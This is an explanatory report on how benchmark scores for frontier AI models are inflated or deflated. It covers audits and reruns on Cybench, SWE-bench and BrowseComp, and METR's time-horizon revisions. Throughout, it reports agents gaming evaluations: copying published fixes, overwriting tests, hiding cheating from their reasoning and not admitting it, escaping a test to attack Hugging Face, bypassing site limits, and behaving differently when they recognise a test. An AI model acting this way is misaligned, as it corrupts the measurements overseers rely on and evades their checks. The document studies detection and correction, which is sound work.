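The Dreadnode study also tested three of these models. With no instruction against cheating, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 tried a shortcut on 56.5%, 21.7% and 43.5% of its challenges, respectively. Under the stricter instruction, the rates were 8.7%, 4.3% and 4.3%. AISI's rate for each model lies between its two Dreadnode rates, as one might expect from tasks with less forcefully worded rules.

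AISI's published capability scores do not need a further discount of 8% to 14%. Those rates include failed attempts to cheat, and AISI's staff manually review transcripts from every capability evaluation they publish to check that cheating has not raised the score. AISI knows of no cheating that escaped review and affected a published score, though manual review cannot rule this out.

Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed developers' reports on their own models and found that none of the four companies that evaluate hacking ability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) reported auditing those results for cheating. Anthropic declared Cybench "saturated" after Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly every challenge. In Dreadnode's baseline runs, that model passed 20 of the 23 challenges, five of them with signs of cheating. For its next model, Opus 4.7, Anthropic excluded cheated runs from the coding scores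 but not from the hacking scores.

Neither AISI nor Dreadnode found that more capable models cheat more often. AISI thinks the details of training, including alignment training, strongly affect how often a model cheats. If so, a forecaster cannot predict a new model's cheating rate from its general ability. Even at a constant rate, cheating could do more damage as models improve, because AISI expects more capable models to find methods that are harder to detect.

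AISI also tested whether an evaluator could ask the model what it had done instead of reading transcripts. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable evidence. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides for each action how much to write. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. An audit that searches only for confessions or only for suspicious reasoning will therefore miss many cases, so a reviewer has to examine the actions themselves.

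### Why estimates for Cybench range from 0.3% to 37%

Earlier audits of Cybench had found much less cheating. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported that in at least 0.3% of the centre's stored runs, the agent had solved the challenge by finding its answer online. *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, April 2026), also known as the Meerkat study, examined leaderboard submissions on several benchmarks. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, it found that 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%) had relied on published solutions or overwritten tests.

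| Audit | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Passes obtained by finding the answer online | All runs | 0.3% |
| Stein, Brown and colleagues | Passes obtained from published solutions or overwritten tests | 464 passes | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, baseline | Passes with any sign of cheating | 506 runs | 15.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, baseline | Runs with any attempt, successful or not | 506 runs | 33.0% |
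| Kouremetis and colleagues, baseline | Passes with any sign of cheating | 210 passes | 37.1% |

The choice of denominator explains part of the difference. Dreadnode's 78 tainted passes are 37.1% of its passes but 15.4% of all its baseline runs. CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs, so the comparable Dreadnode figure is 15.4%, which is still about fifty times as large.

CAISI also used a stricter definition than Dreadnode, which counted any pass in which the agent had searched for a solution. CAISI counted a run only if the lookup led directly to the solution, and a human reviewer confirmed each case. Every model CAISI checked tried at least once to guess a flag without solving the challenge, and some did so in most of their runs. None of these guesses succeeded, but CAISI's figure would have been far higher if it had included failed attempts.

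The agents also differed in how they accessed the web. CAISI's agents found solutions by writing commands or Python code that fetched web pages. Dreadnode's agents had ready-made web search tools, and at baseline no rule barred them from using these to find solutions.

The models in CAISI's logs were also older. CAISI identified only four successful lookups, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, and none by models such as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o. The 0.3% average therefore hides differences between models. If GPT-5 attempted each of the 40 challenges at least once, its rate could have been as high as 7.5%. DeepSeek's R1-0528 is the only model named in both audits, and CAISI found no successful lookup by it, while Dreadnode found no attempt under any instruction. This suggests that newer models account for some of the gap. The evidence from R1-0528 is weak, however, because it solved at most one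 of Dreadnode's challenges in each condition.

Dreadnode's baseline is the closest guide to how many passes need checking when a recent model had open web access and no rule against lookups. If the evaluator blocked the web, none of these percentages applies, because the web was the main way to get the answers.

### Rates on other benchmarks

CAISI found very little successful cheating on SWE-bench Verified among five models from 2025, each of which attempted 498 tasks. o3 passed two tasks by looking up newer versions of the code, which raised its score by about 0.4 percentage points. o4-mini passed five by removing checks or writing code that handled only the tested cases, which raised its score by about 1.0 point. CAISI found nothing to correct for the other three models. On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, at least 4.8% of runs succeeded by crashing the target server. That audit covered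 only 15 tasks, and several models had found the same loopholes, so removing a few faulty tasks would have eliminated much of the inflation.

Later results on coding benchmarks suggest that lookups have become more important. IQuest-Coder-V1 first scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but transcripts showed that it had used the projects' version history. Its corrected score was 76.2%, a drop of 5.2 points, or 6% of the original score. Kouremetis and colleagues report that the rival benchmark DeepSWE's developers attributed 18% to 25% of Claude Opus passes on SWE-bench Pro to use of the version history. This is close to the result of Cursor's rerun, in which Opus 4.8 lost 16% of its score.

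Shao and colleagues tried to apply one method across 15 benchmarks, using a system called HackDetect to examine 2,385 transcripts. For each run, HackDetect reconstructs what the task was meant to test and which information the agent should not have had, then selects suspicious events from the transcript. A language model judges one event at a time and must cite the exact lines that connect the shortcut to the credit the grader gave. HackDetect checks these citations against the transcript, the submitted work and the grader's output, and rejects any that point to records that do not exist.

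The system found evidence of shortcuts and reward hacking in 67.0% of transcripts from Frontier Science, a set of scientific problems, and in 66.7% of tasks on AutoLab. Shao and colleagues could compare scores obtained with and without a shortcut only where a rerun or another fair comparison existed. In those cases, the scores differed by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the differences come only from those cases, subtracting 45 points from a whole benchmark's score would be a mistake.

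HackDetect's definition of a hack is also broad. One AutoLab task is to produce a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparisons that puts a list in order, and the task description mentions that the best known design has been published. The agent submitted that design, which has 60 comparisons, and received full marks. HackDetect counted the score as misleading because the transcript showed no independent search for a design. That is reasonable if the task is supposed to measure discovery, but the agent broke no rule, and an engineer who needed a sorting network would want the published one. Shao and colleagues accept this distinction and argue that behaviour can follow the rules fully and still invalidate the measurement, so their percentages should not be read as rates of misconduct.

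### How often AI auditors are wrong

AI auditors miss some cheating and flag some honest work. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which GPT-5 caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs but missed subtle cases. About 60% of the AI auditors' flags in the study were false alarms.

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common cheating is. Suppose an auditor catches 98% of cheating and wrongly flags 3% of honest runs. If 2% of 100,000 runs involve cheating, it will flag 1,960 cheating runs and 2,940 honest ones, so 40% of its flags will be correct. If a third of the runs involve cheating, as at Dreadnode's baseline, about 94% will be correct. But if the true rate is 0.3%, as in CAISI's logs, only about 9% will be correct. The auditor would then flag 3.3% of all runs, and anyone who took that as the cheating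 rate would overstate it elevenfold. Low published rates are therefore credible only if people have confirmed the flagged cases.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how it combined the judgments of three AI reviewers to reduce false alarms. Each reviewer received the transcript, the original grade, the intended solution, and a rubric for that benchmark's known forms of cheating. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, found that providing the intended solution made it easier for reviewers to recognise an unintended one. Each reviewer rated its confidence in any suspected case from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported only cases that averaged at least 5 and that humans then confirmed. Human confirmation removes false alarms but cannot recover cheating that the reviewers never flagged, so CAISI presents its rates as lower bounds.

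AISI estimated how much cheating its monitor misses by testing it on cases that people had found by hand. This check is sensible, but it may underestimate the misses if the cases that people notice are also the easiest for a machine to notice. Other evidence suggests that automated judges make many errors. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a test in which the best model correctly assessed the safety of 74.42% of 569 agent records. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported a very high false-positive rate for both of its detection methods, one of which used a model to examine the runs.

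Audits also differ in what they look for. The instructions for AI judges in *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for reward-hacking detectors, cover tampering with tests, flattering an evaluator and deliberately underperforming. Flattery may not affect a benchmark score, and deliberate underperformance lowers it, so a detector that applies this definition accurately could still give the wrong correction for inflation. PaperBench, a test of reproducing published research, has a narrower check that is easier to interpret. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), a judge searches the agent's logs for banned web addresses and marks any matching run for review and disqualification.

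Thorough audits can be expensive. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while trying to obtain a benchmark solution. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation, which covered about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long, and a large store of the agents' messages. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse this material, or about $300 per transcript, and still had doubts about the models' findings. An ordinary benchmark run is much shorter and cheaper to check, but costs will rise as agents work for longer.

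### Differences between developers and models

Cheating rates differ so much between models that applying an average could mislead a forecaster who has no access to a model's transcripts. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward-hacking test that puts 20 models through the same 25 scenarios. The test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over the scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

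Even a separate cheating rate for each developer would be too crude. Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The ranking of developers can also change between tests. In AISI's tests in July, all three OpenAI models attempted to cheat more often than both Anthropic models, but in Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI models had the four lowest rates. The two organisations used different tasks, and the later test covered mostly newer models, so the change may not mean that OpenAI's training improved. Either way, a forecaster should not apply a rate from one test to another.

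Small differences in the tracker may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which separates its rate from that of Gemini 3.8 Flash but not clearly from those of several close competitors. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and it has published a conflict-of-interest policy.

The tracker's percentages measure a model's tendency to cheat, not how much cheating inflates its benchmark scores. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. This is a serious failure in a workplace, but it does not raise a SWE-bench score. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of 62.8% does not mean that 62.8% of its benchmark passes are invalid, because a benchmark may offer no usable shortcut, or the model may be able to solve the task without one. A high rate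 is a good reason to read that model's transcripts first, while a low rate gives some reassurance, but only about the kinds of shortcut the scenarios offered.

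## Reruns under changed conditions

A controlled rerun is the most direct way to estimate inflation, because the difference between the original and rerun scores estimates how much the changed condition contributed. For example, a model that copied an answer has to try again without it, so evaluators can see whether it can solve the task itself. Chance variation between runs can still distort the result, and a change that removes leaked answers may also remove help that the task allows.

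### Cursor's reruns without the published fixes

Before rerunning Claude Opus 4.8, Jain had an AI auditor read one transcript for each of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks, all produced at the model's highest effort setting (Max). The auditor did not see which runs had passed. It judged that the model had found the accepted fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of the transcripts, and had taken the fix from the version history that came with the task in 9%. Of the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

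Excluding every pass in which the model looked up the fix would have cut the score by about 55 points, to 32%, but rerunning the benchmark without access to the fixes cut it by only 14.1 points. If the other passes were unaffected, the model solved about three quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had previously looked up. Dan and colleagues found a similar share, two thirds, for another model. The share of passes that involve copying can therefore overstate score inflation several times over.

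Before the agent started, Cursor's stricter harness replaced the project's version history with a single entry containing the current code, then restored the original history for grading. It also blocked network access, except to approved registries for downloading software packages. Jain made both changes together, so the rerun measures only their combined effect, though the audit suggests that the web mattered more. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later changes from the project copies they distribute. Cursor's copies predated that fix, so an evaluator with clean copies should find less inflation from version history.

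Cursor has a commercial interest in the result. It competes with other sellers of coding tools, and Jain's article recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But Cursor also reported that its own model, Composer 2.5, did worst, which it would have left out if it had wanted only to embarrass its rivals. Composer 2.5's SWE-bench Pro score fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, a loss of 20.7 points, or 28% of the headline score, and Cursor no longer treats the standard score as reliable for that model.

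Jain also reran 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. These are some of the results:

| Model and effort setting | Standard harness (%) | Strict harness (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low | 79.51 | 74.36 | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, max | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 |
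| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |

The strict harness changed the ranking as well as the scores. Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth place to last, and Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from fifteenth to eighth. The drop in score grew with each new Opus model, which matters to anyone extrapolating a trend. It did not grow between the two GPT models, whose scores fell by 1.1 to 3.8 points. Jain gives no margins of error, and two runs of the same model can differ by that much by chance. Still, all 18 scores fell, which would almost never happen by chance alone.

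The prompt affects the gap too. Jain saw more attempts to retrieve answers when the prompt included an instruction to work without stopping, so an evaluator using a different prompt could measure a different gap for the same model.

### What a blocked network takes away

An agent with web access can read documentation or the source code of a library the project uses, as a human programmer would. If the rerun also blocks this ordinary help, some tasks will fail without it, and the gap between the two scores will overstate inflation. The gap will understate inflation if other routes to the answer stay open, or if the model memorised the fix in training.

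In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe meeting these difficulties at Poolside, which trains coding models. Over one weekend, the SWE-bench Pro score of a model in training rose by 20% to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks did not rise similarly, so the team suspected reward hacking. They found that the agent was copying fixes from later version history. The same leak existed in Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, in SWE-bench Multilingual.

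After removing the history, the team found agents looking for the original project on GitHub. Blocking GitHub was awkward because the harness needed it to install software and agents had good reasons to read other projects' code there. The block worked well against direct lookups on the SWE-bench benchmarks, but agents also tried web archives, the code-hosting site Bitbucket and package registries. In one run, the agent tried to download another release of astropy, an astronomy library, to read the function it was supposed to repair. Cursor's strict harness left approved registries open, so agents in its reruns may still have been able to look up code this way.

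Some searches are hard to classify as cheating or legitimate work. One task on Terminal-Bench 2.0 involves path tracing, a way of rendering images by simulating light. The agent searched for similar problems and found smallpt, a short published program that it drew on but did not copy directly. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is a central engineering skill. The agent might still fail this task in a rerun without web access. Other tasks cannot run offline. One requires the agent to download a YouTube video of the text game Zork and extract the player's moves, and GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning website for the list of moves instead.

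Poolside did not publish a corrected score, so its experience gives no estimate of inflation, but it does suggest a way to improve such estimates. After a rerun, an evaluator can read the transcripts of tasks the model passed only with access and separate those where it copied the answer from those where it used documentation. For Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, that would mean reading at least a hundred or so transcripts, far fewer than a full audit would require.

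Developers sometimes change these conditions for reasons unrelated to benchmark scores. In October 2026, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after Claude submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Web access may have helped models that Anthropic tested before the change, so comparing their scores directly with those of later models could understate progress.

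### Answers found by search agents

Some benchmarks test whether an agent can find information, so an evaluator cannot block the web. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), most of them at the data company Scale AI, studied what they call search-time contamination, in which a search returns the test question with its answer. *Search-Time Data Contamination* covers three sets of difficult questions: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), SimpleQA and GPQA. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the benchmark, including the answers, on Hugging Face.

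When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the effect on a whole benchmark is only about half a point, because few questions were affected. The true effect may be larger, since *Search-Time Data Contamination* also reports experiments suggesting that other sites leak answers. Using a newer benchmark does not solve the problem because, as Hamin and Edelman point out, an agent can find leaked answers online even if the benchmark came out after the model did.

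Anthropic has made similar corrections on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. In a revision to its technical report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that an improved detector had flagged 11 questions that a group of agents working together had answered by unintended means. Anthropic added the pages that leaked answers to its blocklist, left the rest of the web open, and reran those questions. The agents still answered eight correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

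For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also flagged 11 questions, of which five stayed correct, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. For both models' single-agent results, Anthropic instead marked the newly flagged answers wrong without rerunning them, which lowered Opus 4.6's score by 0.24 points and Sonnet 4.6's by 0.71. This is the largest correction the flagged answers could justify, but it cannot account for leaks the detector missed.

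These corrections are far smaller than the 14 points that Opus 4.8 lost on SWE-bench Pro. The likely reason is that the fix for almost any SWE-bench Pro task is public and easy to find from the project's name, while searches turned up only a small share of the question-and-answer pairs.

### Larger budgets, more attempts and better harnesses

Reruns can also show that a headline score was too low. The broadest test of this kind is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI published in June 2026. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with five runs per task in each condition, and added earlier AISI data on hacking tasks. Every model used the same harness and prompts. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, and when a transcript grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and continued.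 The model could submit up to 999 answers per task.

The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget above the usual maximum and the gain from allowing more submissions after the first. The two gains come from the same runs and overlap, so adding them would count some of the improvement twice.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget tested | Gain from larger budget (points) | Gain from repeated submissions (points) |
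|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains on FrontierMath and HLE varied widely, by about 10 or 11 points either side of the average. The FrontierMath sample also had only 12 problems, so solving one more raises a single run's score by over 8 points. The result is good evidence that the usual budget is too small for hard mathematics, but it is a poor basis for adding 12 points to a particular model's score.

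The gains on coding tasks in the table are smaller than the one reported in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, because they start from a higher budget. The summary reports that performance improved by about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Published evaluations of SWE-bench Pro use between about half a million and 16 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the top of that range. A score may understate the model considerably if the developer tested near the bottom of the range, but hardly at all if the developer tested at the top. Readers need to know the budget before deciding whether to adjust a score upwards.

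The gains from repeated submissions warrant more caution. The researchers counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last submission, which is closer to how people use a model, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

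Half of the runs also gave the model feedback on whether each submission was correct. On HLE, further submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. An attacker can often provide such feedback, since it is usually obvious whether an attack has worked, but someone asking a difficult factual question cannot. The higher figure is therefore more relevant to a safety team assessing hacking ability than to a company buying a research assistant.

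Token budgets matter most on long hacking tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take, so under a fixed budget agents run out of tokens on the longest tasks first. About 8% of its hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

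AISI also estimated the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An earlier AISI test, in March 2026, found the same pattern on a smaller set of hacking tasks. McFadyen and colleagues describe their methods as deliberately simple, so a determined user with tools designed for the job might get better results from the same models.

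More computation can also give a model more opportunity to find leaked answers. In Jain's reruns on SWE-bench Multilingual, moving Opus 4.8 from its lowest to its highest effort setting added 11.7 points in the standard harness but 7.7 points in the strict one. About a third of the apparent benefit disappeared when the model could not reach the fixes. An evaluator who raises the budget to avoid under-elicitation should also close the leaks, or the new score could be too high.

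The choice of harness can change a score more than either kind of correction. On BrowseComp, Sonnet 4.6 scored 74.01% as a single agent and 82.07% in Anthropic's multi-agent setup. That 8-point difference is about fifteen times the multi-agent score's correction for leaked answers. The multi-agent setup may have used more computation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the harness. No standard adjustment for a weak harness would suit every model, since the same change of harness on CORE-Bench raised some models' scores and lowered another's.

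### When a model recognises the test

A rerun is a fair comparison only if the changed condition has no unintended effect on the model's behaviour. Models can pick up clues that they are in a test. In one of Jain's examples, the task was to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but that copy already included the fix. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

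A small experiment in November 2026 suggests that one sentence in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a deliberately tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line at the start of the prompt, stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, lowered the rate to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%.

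The added line did not forbid anything, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues used a strict instruction to cut shortcut attempts by about three quarters. The Fable result is much weaker evidence than theirs because it comes from a few days' work on one environment, and its author calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also exploited weaknesses in a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that had no planted shortcut, so it may hold back only in tests that look like tests of honesty.

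If the result holds more widely, an evaluator could use such a line to estimate what a model can do without shortcuts while leaving its legitimate tools in place. But the lower shortcut rate would not measure how the model behaves when nobody mentions a test, and subtracting only 7% of passes from an ordinary run would leave the score too high. A blocked network could also hint to the model that it is being tested, so part of the gap in a rerun might come from a change in its behaviour and not from the loss of the answers. To check for this, evaluators could keep the network settings fixed and run the tasks with and without the line.

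Anthropic's own tests give some reason to expect the problem on other tasks. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits. In 43% of transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Because the audits tested conduct rather than ability, they cannot show whether awareness of testing has raised or lowered any benchmark score.

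## A measurement revised several times: METR's time horizon

Forecasters rely on METR's time horizon more heavily than on most other measurements of AI. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR also publishes its corrections, so readers can see how much they change the time horizon reported for the same model.

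### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then tested which of those tasks AI models could complete. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they now take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled contractors to attempt the tasks and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 2 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours. If no contractor has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

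METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs of a model on each task, with a token and time limit for each run. Language models, keyword searches and METR's staff flag runs that may involve reward hacking. Several people review the flagged runs before METR settles the scores. By default, METR counts a run with cheating as a failure.

METR fits the following curve to each model's results:

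p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, p is the model's probability of completing it, and h is the time horizon. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

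METR's March 2026 fit gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. The formula then predicts that the model will complete 98% of one-minute tasks, 81% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. These are averages over widely varying tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

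Some tasks are closely related, so METR groups them into families and reduces the weight of each task in a large family. To calculate a confidence interval, it repeatedly draws random samples of families, tasks and attempts, and refits the curve to each sample.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the AI works. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. The contractors lack the background knowledge that an employee has, so METR compares a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer.

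### New tasks in January 2026

One early weakness was the small number of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for leading models at the time, so solving one or two more could lengthen a model's horizon considerably.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, increased the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53 others. Most of the removals and updates dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although people had timed only five of those 31. METR then re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, with these results among others:

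| Model | Horizon on original suite (minutes) | Horizon on suite 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 remained about 196 days, but METR had to reuse the original figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

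METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The revised figures therefore partly correct the earlier ones and partly measure something slightly different. Most of them lie within the original confidence intervals, but the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell to 3.6 minutes, below its original lower bound of 4.0. METR also cautions that the two sets of estimates should agree more closely than those intervals suggest, because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share many tasks.

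At the same time, METR moved its tests to Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software. METR attributes only a small share of the changes to this move, because three models had very similar horizons on the new suite in both harnesses. On the original tasks, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes in the old harness and 164 in Inspect. METR found no statistically significant difference in the model's task scores, but a small difference in scores can produce a much larger one in the horizon.

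Forecasters reacted quickly to the faster trend. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* described it as about tenfold annual growth and treated the current rate as a sign that human-level AI could be only a few years away. The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. METR's doubling time since 2023 implies about sevenfold annual growth, while its doubling time since 2024, 89 days, implies about 17-fold.

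### The fitting error and other modelling choices

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes, a technique called regularization, which made every curve too shallow. The strongest models have most of their results on tasks shorter than their horizon, so a shallower curve lengthens their horizon. For example, if a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, its curve reaches 50% at about 7 hours with a slope of 0.7, but at about 10 hours with a slope of 0.6. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The penalty tended to shorten weak models' horizons, so the mistake also made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

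Later that month, METR published a note on how other reasonable choices would change the results. It concentrated on Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon and was the most sensitive to such choices:

| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count all tasks under 15 minutes as passed | about 9 h |
| Fit one slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
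| Adjust for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Use private tasks only and adjust for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, replacing the model's failures on very short tasks with passes counterintuitively shortens its 50% horizon. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on these tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Replacing them with passes allows a steeper curve, which also nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

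METR tried several other curves that handle these failures differently. For recent models, these curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR also checked how well each method predicted a model's results on task families left out of the fit. The most accurate method used one slope for all models, which gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours, compared with the published 12 hours.

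Public tasks may have contaminated models' training data. METR had released the descriptions and solutions of 34 of the 228 tasks. Excluding them changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%, but lowered Opus 4.6's by 40%. Most of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. On four of its five tasks, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs, up from 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5.

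Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, involve improving a program's performance. The 40% drop is therefore a poor estimate of contamination, but it does show that nearly five hours of a 12-hour horizon depended on a small part of the suite.

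The human times also contain large errors. METR estimates that 80% of individual contractors' times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many that METR has overestimated, because overestimating a task's length moves it toward the top of the range. This inflates the horizons of models that can complete long tasks.

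To estimate the effect, METR added random errors to the human times, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to times with no errors. METR estimated that leading models' 50% horizons should be about 30% shorter, but could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. Capping every task at eight hours reduced recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

These reductions overlap, so they cannot be added together. Combining the noise adjustment with private tasks gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, close to the bottom of its published confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

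Some adjustments would lengthen the horizons. METR's human times leave out failed attempts, even though a person giving up after ten hours is evidence that the task is long. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. In the same analysis, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

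The doubling time was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. This helps forecasters who need the growth rate, but the analysis covers only errors in the human times. Changing the tasks in the January revision had already shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had assigned stronger contractors to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

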